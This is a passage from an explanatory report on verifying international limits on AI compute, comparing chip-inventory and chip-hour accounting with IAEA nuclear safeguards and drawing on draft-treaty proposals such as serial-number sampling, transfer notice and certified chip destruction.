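# Stock and flow accounting for AI compute: missing chips and unreported chip-time

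## Two ways to divert AI compute

Stock and flow accounting for AI compute is a way to check whether a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit on the computing power it uses for artificial intelligence. It uses a stock ledger, which lists which chips exist, who holds them and where they are, and a flow ledger, which records how those chips were used over time. Someone trying to exceed the limit unnoticed can cheat on either ledger. In chip diversion, they remove chips from the declared inventory and run them elsewhere. In chip-time diversion, they leave the chips in place but don't report some of the work done on them. No international limit of this kind is in force, but there are proposals for one and a small technical literature, mostly written since 2023, on how to check compliance.

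The chips are specialised AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which data centres use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a mixed collection in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The operator (the "Prover" in much of the literature) is the company or state that runs the chips and has to show that it complies. The verifier checks the operator's declarations, and could be another government or an international agency.

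### Why an agreement would rely on compute

AI development also needs data, algorithms, skilled people, electricity and often cooling water, and an agreement could in principle track any of these. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compared AI inputs by how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Tracking a general-purpose resource means checking many activities unrelated to AI, and a resource that takes up little space is easy to hide. Algorithms are fairly specialised but take up almost no space. Electricity needs large, visible plants but has many other uses. High-end chips do reasonably well on both criteria. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws the same contrast between chips and intangible inputs, and proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium.

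Two facts about the industry make AI compute easier to account for. The largest training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that this leaves a physical and logistical footprint that only sizable organisations can produce. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a count of chips can begin at very few factories.

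A fixed limit on compute provides less safety each year, because chips get faster and algorithms need fewer of them. Baker and colleagues think it isn't viable to keep any given amount of compute out of reach indefinitely, and they see the purpose of verification as overseeing whatever is near the frontier at the time.

### Chip-hours and FLOP

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Cloud companies already bill in this unit. What a chip-hour yields in computation is a separate matter, which engineers measure in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications that make up a training run. The conversion is a product:

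FLOP = number of chips × seconds of work × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical peak that the work achieves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives this formula for auditing cloud providers and proposes checking the result against the accelerator-hours on the provider's bills.

The last factor, utilisation, is hard to pin down. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, with about 50 per cent common in training. Even an honestly reported run has an ambiguous FLOP total, because chips often recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. If a run needs 10^25 distinct operations and the chips perform half of them twice, the hardware total is 1.5 × 10^25. These are good reasons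 to keep the flow ledger in chip-hours and to use FLOP only when estimating what a given number of hours could have produced.

### The two balances

The stock ledger works like the books of a warehouse. Over any period,

opening inventory + receipts − disposals = closing inventory

Each term has its own evidence. For receipts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have national authorities obtain several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors, and compare them with the clusters that operators declare. For the closing inventory, inspectors can visit a site and check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the records. Disposals are the chips that the operator sold, returned or scrapped. Some scrapping is routine. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056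 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. That is roughly five chips a year, too few to establish a reliable general rate, but it suggests that a fleet of 100,000 would legitimately lose about 450 a year. If the inspectors' count is lower than the left-hand side, the difference is the number of missing chips.

The flow ledger has a balance of its own:

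available chip-hours = verified declared work + idle time and outages + unexplained hours

The left-hand side is the number of declared chips multiplied by the hours in the period. It comes from the stock ledger, as does any error in it. Proposals that build the checking into the hardware also depend on a complete count of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure processor enclosed with each chip that could attest where the chip is and how much compute went into training a model. A claim that nobody trained a model above the limit would still cover only the chips with that processor, and someone would have to know whether those were all the chips.

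On the right-hand side, declared use and idle time count only if they are verified. Otherwise, an operator could declare a real training run but claim twice the hours it took. The surplus hours would count as declared work, so the operator could use them for something else while the unexplained term stayed at zero. An operator could also log a chip as idle while it ran a covert job. The unexplained hours are what remains after the verifier has tested the other two terms, so they include the verifier's own measurement errors as well as any cheating. This whole process is called compute accounting. The verifier adds up the declared use it has confirmed, compares the total with what the chips could have supplied, and checks whether enough is left over for a violation.

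### Equal in size

An imaginary operator has a fleet of 100,000 chips. That is large but plausible, since Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, according to a company disclosure reported by the research group Epoch AI. The arithmetic that follows is this report's own. In a year of 8,760 hours, the fleet has 876 million chip-hours available. An operator who wants 1 per cent of that for undeclared work can get it in at least three ways.

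| What the operator does | Calculation | Chip-hours diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1,000 chips for a year | 1,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 8.76 million |
| Leaves 1% of every chip's hours unreported for a year | 100,000 chips × 87.6 hours, spread out | 8.76 million |
| Runs the whole fleet on unreported work for 3.65 days | 100,000 chips × 87.6 hours, in one stretch | 8.76 million |

The middle row comes to 14.4 minutes per chip per day. In the last row, the same number of hours is diverted in half a week. Nuclear inspectors call the slower pattern protracted diversion and the faster one abrupt diversion.

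The diverted 8.76 million chip-hours yield about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and 10^15 FLOP per second, Shavit's round figure for an H100. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP according to Shavit's table, so the diverted hours would cover nearly five such runs. They also equal 4,000 chips working for three months, which meets Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. This would not be a frontier project today, since frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The FLOP figure is proportional to utilisation, and hours scattered across a fleet may be less useful than hours on a dedicated cluster. In chip-hours, though, the three diversions are the same size, so a verifier who guards against only one of them leaves the operator free to use the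 other two.

### Lasting and perishable evidence

A missing chip stays missing, so if inspectors skip or botch a count, a later one will still come out 1,000 short, even after five years. Shavit relies on this in proposing that inspectors ask to see randomly chosen chips by serial number, to confirm that the operator still has them and has not quietly resold them. A gap in the stock can also be found without an inspection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to estimate that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Even a verifier who arrives late can reconstruct much of a stock's history from manufacturers' sales records.

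The operator has to hide the missing chips again at every count. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged attempt to do this. According to a 2026 US indictment, men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. Such a deception can pass one inspection, but it also has to pass the next, when an inspector might switch the machine on.

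Unreported chip-time leaves no missing chip for inspectors to find. A chip that spent Tuesday night on a covert training run looks the same on Wednesday as one that stood idle, and inspectors cannot go back to observe what it did. Unless an instrument or log recorded evidence at the time, the verifier has to infer the run from other traces, such as staff recollections or a model that no declared work can account for. For this reason, the second half of Shavit's scheme would have firmware on the chip pause it at random moments and save a copy of whatever part of a neural network is in its memory, for inspectors to examine later. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous contents just beforehand.

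Evidence that would otherwise disappear can be preserved if it is recorded in time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes and timestamps a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could then demand the original data months later and check that it matches the hash. This works only if the device was in place when the traffic passed and the operator kept the data.

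This contrast is weaker when the diversion is temporary, because a count can detect missing chips only while they are away. An operator could remove 4,000 chips for three months, gain the same 8.76 million chip-hours, and return them before an annual count. The stock ledger would balance before and after the diversion, but the flow ledger would still have a gap of three months in which nobody verified that the 4,000 chips were idle.

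### Subgoals 2A and 2B, and two borderline cases

Baker and colleagues reach the same division by asking what a verifier has to establish. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the operator described it accurately (subgoal 1A) and that the work as described follows the rules (1B). Subgoals 2A and 2B cover what the operator left out. The verifier must confirm that declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses (2A) and that there are no undeclared large-scale clusters (2B). A cluster here is a set of chips under one controller, whether in one building or many.

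Subgoal 2A should catch chip-time diversion and 2B should catch chip diversion, though the match is close but not exact. Subgoal 2B also covers chips that never entered a declared inventory, which a stock ledger can reveal only by comparing the operator's receipts with the manufacturers' sales. The flow ledger depends on 1A as well as 2A, because if the declared work did not happen as described, the hours claimed for it could have gone to something else. Cankaya and colleagues therefore address 1A and 2A together. They leave 2B out of scope because a device on the cables of a declared site cannot detect a cluster elsewhere. Some rules need only one of these subgoals. Baker and colleagues note that 2B is enough to check a cap on how many chips an operator may own, since how the operator uses them makes no difference.

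Chips hidden inside a declared site are a stock problem, even though the verifier already knows about the building. Baker and colleagues place them under 2B. The hidden chips are missing from the inventory, so their hours never enter the available total and the flow ledger balances without them. Sensors on the declared servers would record nothing unusual. Checking the building itself is more likely to reveal them, and a practice from nuclear inspections would carry over. Inspectors compare a facility with its declared design, partly during construction, to rule out hidden rooms.

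Chips that the operator has written off but still runs are harder to catch, because both balances close. If the operator falsely reports 1,000 failures, disposals rise by 1,000, the closing inventory matches the count, and the flow ledger no longer includes any hours from those chips. This is still chip diversion, but the false disposal records hide the missing chips. The direct remedy is to follow each chip to its destruction, and Baker and colleagues include end-of-life destruction in the chain of custody that they propose verifiers sample. Failure rates are a cruder test. Adding 1,000 false write-offs to the imaginary fleet's roughly 450 genuine ones would more than triple its failure rate, which should prompt questions. Adding only 100 probably would not, but 100 chips running for a year supply 876,000 chip-hours.

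## Abrupt and protracted diversion in nuclear safeguards

The terms "abrupt" and "protracted" come from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. In states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors look for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and material or activities that the state never declared at all. Verifiers of an agreement on AI compute would have similar problems with missing chips, unreported chip-time and secret clusters.

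### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Inspectors can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans around a "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

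The significant quantity is not the minimum needed to build a bomb, though people often mistake it for that, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore points out that this makes the number politically charged in an agency short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) repeats a proposal to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values.

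How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the finished metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA assumes the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the rest of the weapon. Inspectors decide how often to visit using the detection time, which is the time available to catch a step toward a weapon. The standard timeliness goals are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

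Cochran thinks the one-month goal for detecting a diversion is too long. He estimates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which makes the IAEA's conversion time of 7–10 days look realistic. He also thinks a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state that inspectors have caught.

### The material balance

Operators of nuclear plants periodically measure all the material they hold. The time between two such stocktakings is the material balance period, which is commonly a year. At the end of it, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

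MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. This is the same sum as the stock balance for chips. The part in brackets is the inventory expected from the records, and a positive MUF means the operator found less than that.

The glossary defines an abrupt diversion as one in which the operator takes a significant quantity in a single action. A smaller amount can also count if it is a large fraction of the declared inventory. The glossary defines a protracted diversion as one in which the operator takes a series of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period. The annual balance is the main check on protracted diversion. Inspectors also verify inventories between the annual stocktakings, because an abrupt diversion could lead to a weapon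 well before the year ends.

The meaning of the MUF depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies, the bundles of sealed rods that go into a reactor, are items, which the IAEA tracks by serial number. At a site that holds only intact items, such as most reactors and fuel stores, the MUF should be zero, and a nonzero MUF means a mistake or a missing item. To obtain one significant quantity of plutonium, a state would have to remove about two spent assemblies from a common type of power reactor, each of which is a large, numbered object. Liquids, powders and loose pellets are bulk material, which operators have to weigh, sample and analyse. These measurements always have some error, so the MUF of a bulk plant is almost never exactly zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

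### Measurement error at Rokkasho

Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium, are the standard example of how bad this can get. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked through the figures for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, retraces his argument. At Rokkasho, 8 kg is about 0.1 per cent of the plutonium that would pass through in a year, while the typical error in the accounts of such plants is about 1 per cent. The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal is

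E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative measurement error, as a standard deviation, and A is the amount of plutonium processed between stocktakings. The 3.29 is twice 1.645. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, they get a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time.

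Miller calculated an E of 246 kg for one stocktaking a year, which is more than 30 significant quantities and implies a standard deviation of about 75 kg. A state that took 8 kg would therefore set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if it took nothing. Detection is harder at large plants because the error grows with throughput while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. A plant with a tenth of the throughput and the same relative error would have an E of about 25 kg.

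More frequent balances make abrupt diversion easier to detect. About 144 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week, so a weekly balance with a 1 per cent error could reliably reveal a loss of about 5 kg. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate the material still inside the equipment while the plant runs. Protracted diversion would still be hard to detect. Spread over a year, 8 kg is about 0.15 kg a week, roughly a tenth of the weekly error. Inspectors can add up the weekly results and look for a drift, but this works poorly if the same miscalibrated instrument skews them all in the same direction.

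Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, found little sign of improvement in the 15 years since Miller's paper. The IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001, a value that dates from the 1970s and also appears in the agency's 2022 glossary. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. Operators could measure the residue in place only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator eventually spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, which brought the MUF below 10 kg.

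At the Thorp plant in Britain, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Nobody was trying to hide the leak, and the operator had said that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. The accounts indicated a loss before the safety instruments did, but only after eight months.

The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, so a state that took plutonium from Rokkasho would have to evade those as well as the accounting. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. The serious failures involved secret facilities, most notably in Iraq before 1991. This record is reassuring, but a diversion small enough to hide within the measurement error might have gone undetected.

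### Items, bulk material and misuse

Chips are items that have serial numbers, stay intact, and can be counted without being weighed. A stock ledger should therefore balance exactly, and a gap of even one chip needs an explanation. The ways to cheat are also familiar from item facilities. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site for an inspection and using dummy fuel assemblies, which resemble the replica servers in the Super Micro indictment.

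Chip-time behaves more like bulk material. An hour on a chip has no serial number, and the verifier has to estimate how many hours the declared work needed. If a verifier could account for the imaginary fleet's 876 million chip-hours a year with the same 1 per cent error as at Rokkasho, one standard deviation would be 8.76 million chip-hours, the amount the operator wants to divert. (The 1 per cent is borrowed for illustration, and the real error could be much larger.) The alarm would detect this diversion only about a quarter of the time. The chance of detection would reach 95 per cent only if the operator diverted about 29 million chip-hours, equivalent to 3,300 chips running all year. With ten times as many chips and the same relative error, the operator could divert ten times as much with the same chance of detection.

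Chip-time is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect, because nobody can recover an unrecorded chip-hour. Workers at Tokai could eventually clean the missing powder out of the equipment and weigh it.

The comparison with bulk material is also flawed, because an operator who runs an unreported job hasn't removed anything. This is closer to what the IAEA calls misuse, which under a comprehensive agreement means undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared facility. The glossary's example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium, and takes it out again. All the declared fuel is still there, so the material balance closes.

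Enrichment plants, which use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, are an even closer parallel. Cochran quotes Miller on how an operator could understate a plant's capacity, wait for the inspectors to finish their monthly visit, and then feed in undeclared uranium to make extra low-enriched uranium. Inspectors had a good way to detect highly enriched uranium, because tiny particles of it settle on surfaces in the plant. Extra low-enriched uranium was much harder to detect, since the plant was supposed to be making that anyway. A covert training run is hard to detect for the same reason in a data centre that also does declared training. A compute verifier with a reliable chip count has one advantage, because it knows how many chip-hours were available, whereas the IAEA, according to Miller, couldn't confirm the capacity of a centrifuge plant.

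So the operator's conduct is better described as misuse, although errors in the flow ledger build up much as they do in bulk accounting. Treating the conduct as misuse also suggests remedies that don't depend on a balance, such as surprise visits and instruments that monitor the machines while they run.

### What the operator takes, and how fast

An operator can take either chips or chip-time quickly or slowly, so both kinds of diversion can be abrupt or protracted. The table uses the imaginary fleet of 100,000 chips.

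| | Abrupt | Protracted |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Ships 1,000 chips to a secret site at once | Falsely reports about 20 chips a week as failed and keeps running them |
| **Chip-time** | Runs the whole cluster on unreported work for 3.65 days | Leaves 14.4 minutes per chip per day unreported |

Three of these supply the same number of chip-hours in the first year. The false write-offs supply about half as many because the operator has to build up the hidden stock gradually, but they catch up in later years.

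Balancing the books more often helps the verifier detect abrupt diversion of chip-time, but not protracted diversion. A run of 3.65 days uses 1 per cent of the available hours in a year, which could fall within the error of the verifier's estimate. Over the week of the run, it uses 52 per cent, which even a crude estimate should reveal. A diversion of 14.4 minutes a day uses 1 per cent whether the verifier balances the books every year, every week or every day. To detect it, the verifier needs a smaller error or a reliable record of what each chip was doing.

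More frequent chip counts let inspectors notice a missing shipment sooner. They do not reveal false write-offs, which leave both balances closed. The nuclear equivalent is overstating the amount of material a plant has discarded, another concealment method that the IAEA lists.

### What carries over to AI

Baker thinks accounting carries over well from nuclear safeguards to AI chips. In his hypothetical agreement, states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Inspectors would then ask to see a random sample, as in Shavit's scheme. To deal with false write-offs, inspectors or cameras would monitor the destruction of old chips, or operators would have to store them until they were obsolete. He also adapts a rule from nuclear plants that requires operators to hold new deliveries for a minimum time before shipping them on. Without it, an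 operator could always claim that the chips an inspector asked for had just left.

Baker is less confident about checking what the chips are doing. Particles from uranium enrichment can reveal a secret plant, and he sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors also never had to work out, from limited access to code, hardware or models, whether someone was using a computer in a forbidden way. His optimism about verifying chip use rests on mechanisms built into the chips, which would need a lot of research to become secure, affordable and protective of trade secrets. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the stock ledger much more strongly than the flow ledger.

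Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and discusses three in detail. She rates a database of public information, such as news reports, patents and shipping records, as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies, which could include summaries of their compute use, gets a medium rating. Hardware inventories, modelled on the itemised lists of material that states must give the IAEA, get the lowest rating. Companies would submit the inventories confidentially, but only a central body with legal powers could compel them to, and no such body exists.

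Krawec's low rating doesn't contradict Baker's confidence in chip accounts, because Baker assumes that states have already reached an agreement, while Krawec asks what could happen soon without one. The tools Krawec finds most feasible can't complete the account of either chips or chip-time, because both accounts depend on an inventory of how many chips a company has. A public database might expose a suspicious shipment, and a voluntary summary might describe how a company used its chips, but neither establishes how many it has.

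### A significant quantity for compute

Neither Baker nor Krawec proposes a significant quantity for compute. Baker's agreement aims to detect "many" chips at undeclared locations, without specifying a number, and Krawec observes that formal standards for verifying AI development do not yet exist. The closest equivalent is a limit on the size of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds on the compute for pre-training, the first stage of training a model, as a proxy. It says that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, but that AI safety is currently too poorly understood to say how.

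If an agreement banned unapproved runs above 10^25 FLOP, the relevant quantity would be about 7 million chip-hours, assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. That is 0.8 per cent of what the imaginary fleet supplies in a year. For an operator with a million chips, the same quantity would be 0.08 per cent of the annual supply, close to the 0.1 per cent that makes Rokkasho so hard to safeguard. A verifier's ability to detect the loss of one such quantity would therefore depend heavily on the operator's size.

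A significant quantity for compute would also have to fall as algorithms improved, whereas the IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have stood since 1980 because the physics of a bomb stays the same. If fleets keep growing as well, the quantity would become an ever smaller share of the chip-hours that the verifier has to account for. Setting a timeliness goal would require estimating how long an operator takes to turn diverted compute into a useful model.

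According to Lyman, the IAEA once accepted that it couldn't detect the loss of a single significant quantity at large plants, and adopted a looser goal based on what measurements could achieve. It later dropped that goal, which some people saw as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that dropping it may have served to hide how poor the measurements were. A compute verifier would do better to publish both the smallest diversion it can reliably detect and the amount it considers dangerous, so that governments can see the gap between them.

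## The case for counting chips

The most detailed case for putting the stock ledger first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check on each other under an AI treaty, and concluded that the two countries should start by locating the chips. They had in mind an opponent state willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project, and perhaps billions more on hiding it. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues turned the paper's advice into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

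### Chips or data centres

Scher and Thiergart think a verifier that listed buildings instead of counting chips would fail against a determined state. The largest data centres are visible from space, and many are public knowledge, but a state could split a large training run among many small sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites of 5,000, and even if the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a state could easily afford it. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a site of this size would hardly stand out. Hiding it also gets easier with time, because chips' computing power per watt was growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same capacity would need about 2.3 megawatts two years later.

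A list of buildings would also cover too much. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Some of the buildings would house classified government networks, where foreign inspectors would be unwelcome, and any inspector admitted would only be looking for AI chips. Those chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so a verifier can track them from the time they are made.

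Scher and Thiergart would still watch for new data centres, and they think that may be enough for domestic regulation, where cheats have fewer resources. Their worry about small sites depends on distributed training, which spreads one training run over distant locations. In 2024 this worry was partly a forecast. Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but it used its own fast network, and training across 20 secret sites would be considerably different. Even if distributed training works badly, a list of data centres would still include too many buildings, and the chip supply chain would still be narrow.

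### The threshold of 16 chips

The draft agreement would require governments to register every set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, whether the chips share a building or work together over a network. These clusters would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Nobody would lose ownership of their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

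The threshold is tied to the draft's limits on training. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s, working at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would cross the threshold by accident. The authors mention eight chips as a possible stricter limit, but their estimates show that small clusters are hard to find.

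| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. The slower schedule would leave relatively few chips uncovered, because a small number of large data centres hold most of the chips.

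A cheat could also split 1,000 chips into 63 sets, each under the threshold. Running the sets together over the internet would still be illegal, but inspectors who found one might never connect it to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that MIRI has since added a limit on the chips' memory to make this harder.

### Production records

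According to the draft agreement, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. One company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. The draft would have monitors follow new chips from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly, and would halt production at any plant where they couldn't do this.

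Because a factory might under-report its output, Baker suggests measuring production with instruments on the machines, checking the factory's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring everything that leaves. Together these should give a good count of the chips that left the factory, but they can't show where the chips went next.

Chips made before the monitoring began are a bigger problem. No central body has tracked them, so the verifier has to rely on sales records, which may identify only the first buyer. If the records covered 99 per cent of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, about 70,000 chips would be unaccounted for, 70 times as many as the imaginary operator wants to divert. So although a stock ledger should balance exactly from year to year, its opening inventory could be badly wrong.

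The draft rejects tracking only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a negligible share of the total. That would be easier, but even a negligible share could include enough old chips to train a dangerous model.

### Registration, transfer and disposal

Under the draft agreement, each government would submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. By itself the register is only a set of claims, but they are easy to test because every serial number should match a factory record and no two operators should list the same one. Baker and colleagues point out that owners could declare whole clusters without listing each chip, but they agree that a chip registry would make verification easier.

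A register of chips is also easier to ask for than a record of their use. Baker and colleagues consider ownership much less sensitive than use, because declarations of use would include trained models and the code behind them, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. A list of data centres could be used to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

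A register can become wrong the day after an update. By the draft's figures, 1,000 chips that vanished that day could complete seven training runs of 10^24 FLOP before the next update was due. The draft therefore also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. Its technical body, the agency that would run the verification, has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. These records let a verifier follow reported moves, but an operator who is diverting chips won't report the move. The transfer rules help mainly because an operator can't explain a missing chip as a routine transfer if nobody approved one.

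The draft deals with false write-offs by treating broken and surplus chips as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners can't salvage or resell parts without permission, and governments might buy broken chips cheaply to stop anyone from repairing them. An operator who falsely reported 1,000 failures would have to hand over 1,000 chips. It might substitute cheaper chips with copied serial numbers, so before destroying each chip, the inspectors would have to identify the chip itself rather than rely on its label.

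### Asking for serial numbers

The random checks that Shavit proposed let inspectors test a register without looking at every chip. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing and the inspectors ask to see *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − m)^n

When 1,000 of 100,000 chips are gone, each request has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that 300 requests all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors find a gap with a probability of about 95 per cent. Baker gives the same relation the other way round, as the number of checks needed for a chosen probability:

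n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − m)

For 95 per cent and a missing share of 1 per cent, this comes to about 298.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If only 100 of the 100,000 chips are missing, 300 checks find a gap 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors need about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. They need about the same number if 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of a million. Large operators can therefore hide a given number of chips more easily, as with plutonium in large plants, but here the verifier can restore the chance of detection by making more checks. Baker considered an extreme case in which the world had 2.5 billion chips and a violation needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. By his rough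 estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year.

The checks can be spread out, because a missing chip stays missing. Inspectors who ask for 25 serial numbers a week reach 300 after 12 weeks. But 1,000 chips could reach the draft's limit in 12 days. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that chips are missing within that time, the inspectors would have to make 300 checks every 12 days, or about 9,000 a year.

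All this assumes that an inspector can tell a real chip from a dummy. If replicas with copied serial numbers fool inspectors half the time, the chance of finding a gap with 300 checks drops from 95 to 78 per cent. A digital signature is a better test than a serial number. Each H100 contains a private key, a secret number that it can use to sign a message to prove its identity. An inspector could give the chip a random number to sign, which a dummy couldn't do without the key.

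### Counting several sites at once

Suppose the imaginary operator has two data centres, each with 50,000 registered chips, and secretly removes 1,000 from one. If inspectors only count chips, and visit one site in March and the other in April, the operator can move 1,000 chips between the sites so that both counts come to 50,000. Checking serial numbers prevents this, because the borrowed chips are registered to the other site.

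The operator could still bring back the actual missing chips. Random sampling makes this easy, because only about three of the 300 chips that inspectors ask for will be missing, and an operator who receives the list a day in advance can fetch those three. Inspectors should therefore withhold the list until they arrive and then ask to see the chips immediately. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, which would give the operator plenty of time to fetch the chips if it knew which ones they wanted.

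When an operator has several sites, the counts must also happen at the same time. Otherwise the operator could take chips from a site that inspectors have just counted, relabel them, and present them at the next one. If there aren't enough inspectors to count every site at once, they can ban all movement of chips from before the first count until after the last. Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings to search whatever leaves during a count. The need for simultaneous counts is one reason the draft agreement would consolidate chips into fewer facilities, since inspectors can manage four counts at once but probably not 400.

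### Innocent gaps

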